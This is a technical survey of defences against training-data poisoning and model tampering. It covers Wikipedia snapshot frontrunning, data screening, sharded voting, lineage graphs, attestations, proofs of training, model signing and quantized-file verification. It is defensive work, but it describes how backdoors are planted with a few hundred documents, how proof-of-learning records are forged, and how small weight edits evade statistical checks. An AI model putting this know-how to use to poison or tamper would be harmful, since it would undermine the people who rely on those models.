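Hashes do not protect against frontrunning poisoning, the other weakness that Carlini and colleagues studied. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its articles twice a month. The copying program went through the articles in a predictable order, so someone could make a bad edit shortly before it reached a particular one. Moderators might reverse the edit within hours, but the published snapshot would still contain it. The snapshot's hash would be valid because it was computed after the bad text was added.

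The researchers used Wikipedia's edit history, without making any edits themselves, to estimate that an attacker could have inserted malicious edits into a snapshot's copies of 6.5% of English articles. They made cautious assumptions about timing but ignored bans on suspicious users and limits on how fast one person can edit, so a real attacker would probably have managed less. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, partly because their smaller size makes it easier to predict when each article will be copied.

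The remedy is to give moderators more time. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when a given article will be copied. It could also delay releasing the snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. The researchers estimated that moderators reverse about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. A provider can get some of the same benefit by holding a downloaded snapshot before using it and removing edits that have since been reversed. But waiting won't help with an edit subtle enough that no moderator objects to it.

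General web crawls are harder to protect because they have no original version to hash and no moderators to correct mistakes. The NSA and its partners recommend looking for agreement between sources, for instance by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule also excludes accurate material that appears only once.

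### Quarantine, screening and approval

Quarantine means keeping new data in isolated storage that no training program can read. This allows time for corrections and limits the damage if the files are an attack, as in the Hugging Face intrusion that began with a malicious dataset. The agencies advise against storing suspicious data, but a provider that deletes all of it has nothing left to investigate. A reasonable compromise is for the provider to keep a sample in isolation, along with the hashes of whatever it rejects, so that it can recognise the same files if they appear again.

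Screening starts with simple checks for broken files, missing labels and duplicates. An outlier check then flags records unlike the rest. Software converts each record into a list of numbers, so that similar records have similar lists, and measures how far each list is from its nearest neighbours. A reviewer examines any record beyond a chosen distance. This works well for finding a photograph of a lorry in a collection of faces, but badly for finding several hundred poisoned documents that share a trigger, because they resemble one another and so have close neighbours.

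A cluster check looks for small groups of records that a model processes differently from others with the same label. The provider trains a trial model on the new data and compares its internal activity on records that share a label. Suppose the images labelled "no mask" form one large group and one small, tight group. The small group may contain a trigger that the model has learned to use in place of the face. It may also just contain photographs taken at night, so someone has to inspect the images. The method suits small classifiers, which take little compute to train. For a language model, the trial run takes a lot of compute, and ordinary web text has no labels to group by.

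Dell's patents describe a test for new samples that someone has assembled from old ones. The example is an image that is half cat and half dog, apparently made by joining two pictures already in the training data. If labelled "cat", the image could blur the boundary the model has learned between the two animals. Comparing new samples with old ones could expose the splice. But developers sometimes join training images deliberately to make a classifier more robust, and the test would flag those too. It would also miss a new photograph with a small trigger in one corner.

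Every screening method needs a threshold, and a stricter one catches more poisoned documents but also wrongly flags more clean ones. Suppose a million documents include 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean documents. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about 10,000 clean ones, so about one in 45 flagged documents is poisoned. A reviewer would need weeks to read them all.

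For a large language model, it may be sensible to discard everything flagged without reading it, since losing 1% of the text does little harm. The 25 poisoned documents that remain might be too few to matter, because in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments 100 documents failed to plant the backdoor and 250 succeeded. But an attacker who knows about the filter can plant ten times as many documents.

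Discarding unusual records is riskier for a fraud model, because fraud is unusual and the filter may remove the examples the model needs. Careless filtering can also remove the experiences of marginalised groups, according to earlier research cited by Carlini and colleagues.

At the approval step, someone who didn't collect the data should check that the record is complete and sign a decision listing the dataset's hash and its permitted uses. Approval has little value if engineers can bypass it, so the training system should refuse any dataset whose hash isn't on the approved list. A lineage graph, which links datasets to the models trained on them, can then start from that hash.

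### Training that tolerates some poison

Some poisoned data will get past any intake process. To limit its effect, deep partition aggregation divides the dataset into k separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and returns the answer that gets the most votes from the models.

Each record goes into only one shard, so a poisoned record can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. A lead of g votes therefore survives about g/2 poisoned records. Suppose 47 models classify a camera image, and "mask" leads "no mask" by 23 votes, 35 to 12. If 11 poisoned records each switch one vote, "mask" still wins 24 to 23, but a twelfth could reverse the result.

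This guarantee holds for any kind of poison, even if nobody detects it. It requires repeatable training, and each record's own content must determine its shard, so that adding one record doesn't move the others. Altering an existing record can count as two changes, because the old version may leave one shard and the new version enter another. The protection also varies from answer to answer, and an answer decided by a close vote has almost none.

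The NSA and its partners likewise recommend combining several distinct models, but distinct designs alone don't provide the guarantee, because models trained on the same poisoned dataset can learn the same backdoor.

The drawbacks are often acceptable for a small image classifier. Each of the 47 models is trained on only a forty-seventh of the data, so training them all takes roughly as much computing power as training one model on the full dataset. However, every answer requires running all 47 models, and each is less accurate than a model trained on all the data.

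The loss of data is much more serious for a large language model. Splitting the 260 billion tokens behind Souly and colleagues' largest model into 47 shards would leave about 5.5 billion per shard, enough at the same ratio of tokens to parameters for a model with only about 280 million parameters. Voting can't supply abilities that none of these small models has. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes, which would require more than 500 models. Votes on free-form answers are also hard to count, since two models rarely write the same paragraph.

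A provider could instead start from one large model and fine-tune a separate copy on each shard. This takes far less compute to train and limits the effect of poison in the fine-tuning data. However, it does not protect against a backdoor in the original model, which every copy would inherit.

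## Recording which data went into which model, and proving it

Some bad data gets past even a careful intake process, and a provider may not learn of it until months after training. The provider then has to find every model trained on the data and everyone who received those models' outputs. It can do this quickly only if it kept the right records at the time.

### The lineage graph

A lineage graph has a node for each source, dataset, training run, model version and output. An arrow, called an edge, from one node to another means that the second derives from the first. Edges lead from a source to the datasets that include its data, from a dataset to the training runs that use it, from a run to the model version it produces, and from that version to its outputs.

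A run that updates an existing model also has an edge from the earlier version. If an output later becomes training data, as machine-written text often does, another edge leads from that output to the new dataset. The graph has no loops as long as each node stands for one fixed thing. A provider that corrects a dataset should therefore add a new node for the corrected copy and keep the old node, because earlier models learned from the uncorrected data.

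The forward query starts from a bad source and finds everything it may have affected:

1. Put the bad node on a list.
2. Take a node off the list and mark it as affected.
3. Add to the list every unmarked node that derives directly from it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

The backward query starts from a bad output and finds its possible causes:

1. Put the output on a list.
2. Take a node off the list and mark it as a possible cause.
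3. Add to the list every unmarked node from which it directly derives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

A service that answers a million requests a day needs only a log line for each output, with the version, the time and the recipient. It doesn't need a separate node for each output, because all the outputs of one version share that version's ancestors. If the service adds documents to a request, the line should list those too, because the output also derives from them.

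A company that fine-tunes another developer's model, or calls one through an API, can record that model only as a source whose own training data and parent models are unknown. The company can still query the record forward from that model to find everything built with it.

### An example with one bad supplier

Suppose a provider trains version v0 of a fraud model on dataset D0, which contains 1,000,000 payment records. Each month it updates the model with a batch of 100,000 new records, labelled D1, D2 and so on. Supplier S7 contributes 20,000 records to each of D2 and D4.

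| Version | Starts from | New data | Records used so far | S7's records so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | Nothing | D0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| v1 | v0 | D1 | 1,100,000 | 0 |
| v2 | v1 | D2 | 1,200,000 | 20,000 |
| v3 | v2 | D3 | 1,300,000 | 20,000 |
| v4 | v3 | D4 | 1,400,000 | 40,000 |
| v5 | v4 | D5 | 1,500,000 | 40,000 |

After v5 goes into service, the provider discovers that 2,000 of S7's records in D2 are poisoned. A forward query from those records marks D2, the run that used it, v2 and all of v2's outputs. It then follows the edge from v2 to the next run and marks v3, v4, v5 and all their outputs, but not v0 or v1, which are clear.

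The edges between versions show that v2 to v5 are all tainted, meaning that they learned from bad data directly or through an ancestor. The run that produced v3 didn't use D2, but it started from weights that D2 had already changed. A provider that searched only for runs that used D2 would find v2 and wrongly conclude that v5, the model now in service, was clean. Taint alone doesn't establish that any particular answer is wrong.

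Starting the query from S7 itself adds D4 to the results. Nobody has shown that S7's records in D4 are bad, but they came from the same supplier. The list of versions stays the same, but there are 38,000 more records to inspect: the other 18,000 in D2 and the 20,000 in D4.

The backward query is less precise. If a customer reports a bad answer from v5, the query returns all six datasets and every source behind them. The provider can narrow this down by running the same input on its stored versions. If v1 answers correctly and v2 doesn't, D2 and the run that used it are the most likely causes. However, poison can build up over several updates. Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, so an attacker who spread the poison over D2 and D4 might produce no visible effect until v4.

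Now suppose the provider kept only file names, so that its record for v2 consists of "payments_final.csv" and "model_latest". It could not answer these questions:

- Has anyone changed the contents of the file since the training run?
- Which 20,000 of the records in D2 came from S7?
- Does D4 contain copies of the 2,000 poisoned records?
- Did v3 start from v2, or did someone train it afresh from v0?
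- Which version produced the answer that a customer received in March?

Without more information, the provider would have to treat all 1,500,000 records and every output since v0 as suspect. If it had hashes of individual records, it could compare those of the 2,000 poisoned records with those of the 100,000 records in D4 in seconds, although this would find only exact copies. At 32 bytes per hash, a common size, the hashes for all 1,500,000 records would take up 48 megabytes. Hashes for a billion web documents would take up 32 gigabytes, which is still small compared with the documents themselves.

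### Making the record hard to alter

An administrator can edit an ordinary database without anyone noticing, and the temptation to do so is greatest just after a problem is discovered. Cryptography can make such edits visible to anyone who checks, but it can't prevent them.

A Merkle tree reduces a whole dataset to one hash while keeping each record checkable. For a dataset of four records, the provider hashes each record, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into a single value called the root. Changing any record changes its hash, the hash above it and the root, so anyone who saved the root can detect the change.

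The tree also allows short proofs that a record belongs to a dataset. A tree for the 100,000 records in D2 has 17 levels of hashing, so the provider can prove that it contains a particular record by supplying 17 other hashes, about 540 bytes. The person checking combines them one by one with the record's own hash and compares the result with the published root. The other 99,999 records stay private. If the provider sorts the records by hash, it can also prove that a record is absent by showing the two neighbouring hashes between which the missing one would fall. Again, this rules out only exact copies.

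In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) hash each record together with its source, its licence and a hash of the code that prepared it. If the hashes for D2 included S7's name, nobody could later reassign D2's records to another supplier without changing the root.

Attestations extend the protection from datasets to the steps between them. The attestation for the run that produced v2 is a signed statement that lists the root of D2, the settings, and the hashes of v1, the training code and v2. It also includes the hashes of the attestations for D2 and v1. If someone replaces the attestation for D2, the replacement's hash won't match the one in the attestation for v2, or in anything built on v2.

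The attestations then go into an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a detailed version that adds an entry after each training step or at chosen checkpoints. An entry contains the step number, the IDs of the documents in that batch, the model's test scores and a value that fixes the updated weights. A chain of hashes connects the entries:

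h_t = SHA-256(h_(t−1) ‖ entry_t)

Here h_t is the hash after step t, SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means placing one item after another. The chain starts from a value that fixes the initial weights. Each hash depends on the one before, so changing the entry for step 50 changes every later hash.

An auditor checks four things in this ledger: that the document list matches the value published for the dataset, that recomputing the chain gives the published final hash, that the first and last weights are the expected ones, and that the recorded scores agree with the entries. Each document ID should be a hash of the document. If the IDs are only names, the first check has the same weakness as a list of file names.

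When the provider writes the log matters as much as how it writes it. If it commits to D2's root before training, it can't simply remove S7 from the list after the trouble starts. But if it controls the only copy, it can still discard the whole log and build a new chain that looks just as orderly. To rule this out, the provider can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, or use a log that someone else runs.

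### Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines these techniques in a working prototype. The prototype is designed for models that pass through several organisations, such as a company that collects the data, a cloud company that trains the model and a public site that distributes it.

A program called an attestation client runs alongside the training pipeline and hashes every file that enters or leaves it. The pipeline runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the cloud company's software. The hardware measures the program inside the TEE by hashing it. After each operation the client lists the inputs, the outputs and details of the system, and signs the list with a key generated inside the TEE.

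These attestations go into a transparency log, an append-only record that outsiders can inspect. The log stores them in a Merkle tree, together with the approved hashes of datasets, models and software. Each stage can have its own tree, whose root becomes part of the next stage's tree.

Before a pipeline uses a file, Atlas first confirms that the expected party signed the file's record and that the file's hash is approved. It then uses the TEE's evidence to check that the expected software produced the file. Finally, it traces the file's ancestors as far back as the verifier's policy requires. In the example, a check on v2 before the next update could extend to D2 and v1, and from there to D0.

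D2 would pass all of these checks, because S7 did supply the records and nobody altered them afterwards. Atlas would help only once the provider had found the poison by other means. The provider could then remove D2's hash from the approved hashes, so that later checks on v2 and its descendants should fail. It would also have to clear the stored results, because Atlas saves time by not rechecking files that have already passed.

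The prototype uses Intel TDX for the TEE and extends Rekor, a public log for software signatures, to hold the attestations. Spoczynski and colleagues tried it on fine-tuning BERT, an older and fairly small language model, and on fine-tuning rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. Some of the rerankers were built on models with about 2 billion parameters.

Training took less than 8% longer in all their tests. In their earlier article, Spoczynski and colleagues reported an increase of 6% to 8%, which included creating, checking and signing the records, updating the log and collecting the hardware's evidence. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results and running checks in parallel reduced it by up to half.

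Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary, and the results provide little evidence about the largest models, which developers train on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips. The prototype protects transfers between the main processor and the GPU, but the researchers describe hardware attestation for GPUs as an open problem and leave training across several TEEs to future work. They cite an earlier study, which Spoczynski co-wrote, that measured less than 10% overhead for models such as Llama 2 in Intel's TEEs, so the overhead may remain tolerable for larger models.

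Atlas also assumes that the transparency service and the verifiers are honest and that the hardware has no known flaws. It doesn't cover physical attacks on the machines or side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use.

### Standard formats for the record

The software industry already uses several formats to record how programs are made, and some of them now cover models, so a provider doesn't have to invent its own. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) summarises four of these formats.

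| Format | What it records | What it could contain for v2 |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA provenance | How and where a system built a file, with the settings and dependencies | The training job, its settings, and the hashes of D2 and v1 |
| in-toto | Verifiable claims about the steps in a supply chain | Signed statements that one team approved D2 and another ran the training |
| CycloneDX ML-BOM | An inventory of models, datasets, frameworks and configurations | D2, v1 and the training software, listed as components |
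| SPDX AI profiles | An inventory covering much the same items in a different format | The same components |

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) offers both a format and guidance that a company can adopt in stages, and developers have started to use it for fine-tuning. With in-toto, a pipeline's owner can also specify who may carry out each step and in what order. A consumer's software can then reject a model if someone skipped the approval of its data.

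CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for bills of materials, which list the parts in a product. A provider can use these lists to find every model that contains a bad component. They don't by themselves establish what happened during training, so a provider will probably want one of them plus SLSA or in-toto records.

If the provider records D2 as a single file, none of the formats will show S7's share of it. The provider could instead store each supplier's contribution separately and record D2 as their combination. This is easy when the data arrives but may be impossible after the records have been merged and shuffled.

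A bill of materials can also mix facts with guesses. Koch describes kBs-aibom, a tool that labels each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. These labels would help a provider that adapts a downloaded model, since most of what it knows about that model's training comes from what the developer declared.

### A signer can sign a false statement

A statement with a valid signature can still be false. Suppose an engineer signs the attestation for v2 and correctly lists D2, but the training program also reads an unlisted file of 500 poisoned documents. The hashes match, the chain is unbroken and the log entry predates the training run, but the record omits some of the data v2 learned from. Similarly, S7 could sign a statement that its records came from real customers when it had invented them.

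Koch's rule is that evidence should count only towards the claims its source can establish. For example, a signed SLSA record can support a claim about how a model was built, but a bill of materials can't show that the model is safe.

Requiring a second signature from someone with different interests makes the record harder to falsify. A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides stronger evidence because the hardware, rather than an employee, attests to which program ran. This helps only if someone has read that program. If the approved training code can fetch extra data from the network without recording it, the run will still pass attestation.

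If the program measured by a trusted execution environment (TEE) hashes every batch of training data just before using it, the hardware's evidence covers that data. The verifier then has to trust the chip, its maker and whoever reviewed the code. Akgül and colleagues' argument that TEEs alone cannot settle disputes about which data a trainer used therefore seems too strong.

### Checking the training by repeating it

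The most direct check is to train the model again. For a small fraud model, an auditor with v1, D2, the training code and the random seed could repeat the update in a few hours and compare the result with v2. The two will match exactly only if the software and hardware are set up to give repeatable results. For a large language model, repeating the training takes about as much computation as the original run, so researchers have looked for checks that need less.

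Proof-of-learning, introduced in a 2021 paper, was an early attempt to prove which data went into a model. The trainer saves the weights at intervals, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier picks some of those intervals, repeats the training and checks that the result is close to the next saved weights. The verifier has to accept small differences because different chips round numbers differently.

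Attackers can exploit that allowance by inventing a series of saved weights, each close enough to the next. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), which shares an author with the original proof-of-learning paper, presented ways to forge a record with little computation for a model that the forger had not trained. *OVIG* (2026), a more recent proposal for verifying training, cites this work. Akgül and colleagues also note that a trainer can manipulate the logs or choose which parts to keep.

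Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different protocol in 2023, specifically for verifying training data. It relies on a language model fitting text unusually well for a short time after training on it. A verifier with the weights saved during training can test whether the model fits each batch best around when the trainer claims to have used it, and so needs to repeat much less of the training.

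Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that this method rarely detects undeclared additions to the training data. Signs that the model learned from the declared data don't rule out such additions. This is a serious gap for a provider worried about backdoors, because a few hundred extra documents may be enough to plant one.

Liu and Sharma's system records every update during training. Each entry contains a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the model's state before and after the update. The system fingerprints the weights by combining them in fixed, randomly chosen proportions and hashing the results. A cheat has to alter many weights at once to keep this fingerprint unchanged, which makes the false update easier to detect. The system also repeats a random sample of updates and checks that each gives the recorded result.

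If the system repeats each update with probability p, the chance that it repeats none of k false updates is (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, it has about a 95% chance of repeating at least one of 300 false updates, but only a 1% chance of repeating the false update if there is just one. An attacker would therefore try to fit the undeclared data into as few updates as possible. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study came to about 420,000 tokens, which could fit into one update of a large training run. This doesn't establish whether one update would leave a lasting backdoor.

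Liu and Sharma tested their system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. A verifier can use the finished record to check whether a given sample was in the training data.

In the practical version, the program that signs the entries is a weak point because it runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to hide the keys and assume that the trainer can't copy or change it. Researchers have broken many published schemes of this kind, so scrambling protects a key less well than hardware does. The version that Liu and Sharma use for their formal proofs replaces the signing program with cryptography, but it runs more slowly.

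### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince a verifier that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The verifier doesn't need to trust the trainer, its employees or its hardware. For training, the proof works roughly as follows:

1. The trainer publishes commitments to the data and the starting weights. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, hiding a value while preventing the trainer from changing it later.
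2. The trainer performs a training step and commits to the intermediate results.
3. For each matrix multiplication, the trainer restates the result as an equation between polynomials, and the proof checks it at random points. A false equation would fail at almost all of them.
4. For operations that don't reduce to simple arithmetic, the trainer proves that each pair of input and output values appears in a public table of correct pairs.
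5. The verifier checks the resulting proof, which takes much less work than the training step.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning the natural place to start, because methods such as low-rank adaptation change only a small set of added weights. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that every part of such a training step was computed correctly on six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The proof covers the model's prediction, the calculation of how each added weight should change, and the change itself.

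On one Nvidia A100 GPU, producing the proof for a single training example took 122 to 249 seconds, and making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Verification took less than 4 seconds. At that rate, proving a fine-tuning run on 1,000 examples would take three to nine days, depending on the model, and proving one on 100,000 examples, the size of D2, would take between eleven months and two and a half years. A provider could divide the work among many GPUs, but the total GPU time would stay the same.

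The proof's security depends on the discrete logarithm, a mathematical problem that today's computers can't solve at the sizes used but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could. The NSA and its partners recommend quantum-resistant signatures for data records, but these proofs are not quantum-resistant.

Akgül and colleagues report much lower overhead. In their scheme, the trainer publishes the Merkle root of the dataset, the hash of the starting weights and a list of rules before fine-tuning starts. The trainer can then publish the random seed, which lets a verifier work out which records belong in each batch. If the records are private, the trainer instead proves that every hidden record in the batch comes from the dataset with the published root. The rules can limit how much of each kind of data is used in training, for instance by capping medical records.

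Each step took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds to prove, depending on the number of added weights. The system combined 10,000 of these proofs into one in about nine minutes on four GPUs. Checking the final proof took under 200 milliseconds. Running the rule-enforcing software in a TEE added 3% to 6% to the time.

These figures warrant caution because a step in this study normally covers 64 examples, which makes the proving time per example hundreds of times lower than Liao and colleagues measured, even allowing for extra GPUs. A much smaller base model could explain the gap, but the description of the experiments doesn't give the base model's name or size. The method also replaces ordinary arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised perplexity by 2% to 3%.

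Full training is harder to prove than fine-tuning because every weight can change at every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects performance figures for earlier systems, including Kaizen (2024), which needed 882 seconds to prove one step for an image classifier with about 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a 1,000-step update would take about ten days. For a classifier that small, repeating the update is usually simpler than proving it, unless the data must stay secret.

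Liang and colleagues say that proving the full training of a large language model takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Their system instead lets the trainer prove what score the finished model gets on an auditor's test passages. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the passages, so it can't adjust the model to suit the test.

The proof would take an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion. Committing to the weights of the 13-billion-parameter model would take about another half hour, once per model. These estimates come from timing individual operations on artificial numbers and adding up the results. The score does not show what data the model was trained on, so a tainted model could pass with a valid proof.

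| Method | What a successful check supports | Largest model | Reported cost | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues | The approved software processed the recorded files | About 2 billion parameters | Under 8% more training time | The processor, the log's operator and the review of the training code |
| Training Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma | The updates probably used the recorded data | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time | The scrambled signing program |
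| zkLoRA, by Liao and colleagues | The trainer calculated each fine-tuning step correctly on the committed data | 13 billion | About 5 to 13 minutes per example | The cryptography |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | The finished model gets a certain score | 13 billion, estimated | About 2 minutes per test, plus the commitment | The cryptography |

A proof of training can also help answer questions that arise later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the provider commits to its dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. An auditor can later request the result of a calculation on the committed material. After the discovery about S7, for example, an auditor could find out how many of the committed records match the 2,000 poisoned ones without seeing the rest of the dataset. But the provider must have made the commitments and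 the proof beforehand. If it starts keeping records only after v5 is in service, it can only repeat the training from whatever data and saved versions it still has.

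## Checking that the model being served is the model that was approved

In the fraud example, complete training records could prove that the provider trained v5 on the datasets it approved, even if the servers were still running v3. The provider therefore has to check the files each server loads, the settings around them and the answers it returns.

### How model signing works

Model signing applies a digital signature to a model's whole package of files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

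1. The publisher lists the files in the model's package, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. A program computes a hash of each file and records it beside the file's name.
3. The publisher signs the whole list with a secret key.
4. The publisher distributes the signed list as a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
5. Before loading the model, the recipient's software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

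The software package *model-signing 1.1.1*, which implements the method, signs a list of file paths and hashes. One signature covers the whole list, so an attacker can't combine the weights of v5 with the configuration of v4, even though both are genuine.

An attacker can sign a model with a different key, so recipients must decide in advance whose signature they will accept. The format works with a company's own certificates, a plain key pair, or Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to the signer's login and records it in a public log.

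Besides checking the signature, the loading program needs a current list of approved versions and should refuse to load any other. After the provider discovers the poisoned records from supplier S7, its signatures on v2 to v5 remain valid because nobody has altered those files. An intruder or a careless engineer could then load v3, and it would pass the signature check.

Contributors to the format came from Google, HiddenLayer, NVIDIA, Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, among others. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, but not every contributing company necessarily signs its models. The OpenSSF group and the Coalition for Secure AI, which published *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), are working to add details such as training data sources, model version and hardware to the signed record.

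### The cost of hashing a large model

A small fraud model takes a fraction of a second to hash, so a server can check it at every start. Larger models take long enough that engineers may be tempted to skip the check. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model with about 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At that speed, assuming four bytes per weight, a 100-gigabyte model would take nearly seven minutes and a two-terabyte model more than two hours. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) also reports several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model. Splitting the weights into many files and hashing them in parallel shortens the wait.

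An ordinary hash function is slow on large files because each step needs the result of the one before. A Merkle tree removes that dependence. Gan and Ghodsi divide the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, which gives about 780,000 blocks for GPT2-XL at four bytes per weight. Thousands of GPU threads hash the blocks at the same time, and the program then combines the results.

Gan and Ghodsi's fastest tree design computed hashes between 11 and 269 times faster than the ordinary processor did. The gain was smallest with SHA-256, because modern processors have special instructions for it. The largest model they tested was GPT2-XL, on a single GPU, so their results don't establish the speed for a model spread over dozens of chips. Their system can also produce a separate hash for each layer, so a company that fine-tunes only a few layers can prove that it didn't change the others.

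Hashing the weights on the GPU also has a security benefit. If the main processor hashes a file before the GPU loads it, someone with access to the machine can change the weights in between. Hashing the weights once they are in GPU memory detects such a change.

Gan and Ghodsi assume that any tampering happens before the weights reach the GPU and that the checking program is sound, so the check doesn't protect against later changes or an intruder who replaces that program. Spoczynski and Melara want the hardware to attest to the check, but this depends on Intel TDX Connect, a technology for extending a trusted execution environment (TEE) from the processor to the GPU. On existing hardware, their framework offers only the faster hashing.

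### Hugging Face after the July 2026 intrusion

Many providers download their models from Hugging Face, so the intrusion there in July 2026 raised the possibility that those files were no longer the ones their developers had uploaded. In its statement of 16 July, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It had also checked its container images (packaged software ready to run) and published software packages, and found them clean. The intruder did reach some internal datasets and service credentials.

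Hugging Face followed this with a 23-page report (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company found that no unauthorised code or workflow changes, images or packages had gone out through its software supply chain. It also found no sign that the intruder had written to a database from the machines the company examined. Dubach points out that these findings are limited. They don't establish that the intruder lacked the access to send out an unauthorised package.

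A provider can make its own check if it saved a model's hashes before the intrusion, or if the developer signed the model with a key kept somewhere else. It then only has to hash the files again. A provider with neither has to rely on Hugging Face's investigation, because a hash first recorded after the intrusion can't reveal an earlier change.

### Why a signature on the original doesn't cover a quantized copy

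Quantizing a model changes its hash, so the original signature won't match the quantized file. For models that people download and run themselves, the person who quantized the model often has no connection to the company that trained it. The quantizer can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who published it. A quantizer who adds a backdoor can still produce a valid signature.

The only way to show that a quantized file came faithfully from the signed original is to repeat the quantization and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often outsiders have the information to do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a file format that many people use for running quantized models on their own computers. Two contained no weights, which left 198, from 61 publishers. For one file in each repository,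 they checked whether an outsider could find four things:

- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantization software
- the importance matrix, if the publisher used one, which holds measurements of how much each weight matters
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the quantization software

None of the 198 repositories recorded all four. The weights and any importance matrix were available for as many as 148, but Liu and Tsai counted a model's weights as available if the base model's were public, which is generous for fine-tuned models. Under a stricter rule, the number was 111. The GGUF format has no field for the build environment, so no file could meet that requirement. The researchers also searched the model cards, which are publishers' descriptions of their models. Nineteen listed the software release, but none listed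 the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting that turned out to matter.

This result means that publishers don't record enough for others to rebuild the files, though rebuilding is possible. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight quantized files from four repositories of Qwen models, all from one publisher that had released unusually complete information. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they rebuilt one exactly. With two further settings, they rebuilt seven on x86 processors, the kind in most servers, and five on arm64, the kind in recent Apple computers.

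One missing setting was the precision used for each part of the model. A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests about four bits per weight, but the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision. Anyone can read these choices from the finished file, although the software's standard option for that label doesn't reproduce them.

The other setting was floating-point contraction, which lets a processor do a multiplication and an addition as one operation. The result is rounded once instead of twice, so the last digit may differ. The quantizer tries many scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales have nearly equal errors, a rounding difference that would normally hardly matter can change which one it keeps, and so change the numbers stored for the block.

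The eighth file came from an older release of the software, which adapts itself to the exact processor it is compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and none matched. On arm64, two more files failed because all-zero blocks had different bytes, a harmless difference since the numerical values were the same. The result was better for an IBM Granite model from the same publisher, as both of its files could be rebuilt on x86.

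An outsider also needs the publisher's own importance matrix. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same model and text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the publisher's. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, but using the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 weight arrays.

Turning contraction off made the results identical on both types of processor for all four quantization formats in one of their tests. It raised perplexity by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. The software's developers had received a proposed change that would turn contraction off but hadn't adopted it by September 2026.

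A provider that quantizes its own model can check the result more easily than an outsider can, because it can save every setting it uses. It should sign a record linking the hash of the original weights to the recipe, the importance matrix, the build environment and the hash of the result. Liu and Tsai recommend such a record for public models too, with independent parties repeating the quantization and publishing their results in an append-only log.

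### When an inexact rebuild could hide tampering

A slight difference between the rebuilt file and the published one may come from rounding or from an attack. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could tell the two apart. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rounding differences changed about 0.22% of the 4-bit weights, each by a small amount. Deliberately moving a weight to the next value it could hold made a change roughly 20 times larger.

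This makes crude tampering detectable, but an attacker can still make some changes without being detected. When the checker didn't know which environment had produced the file, about two million altered weights, just under 0.2% of the 4-bit weights, could pass as rounding differences. A targeted attack needed far fewer altered weights. The researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by making small edits to the numbers for a single token, and none of their three statistical tests detected the edits.

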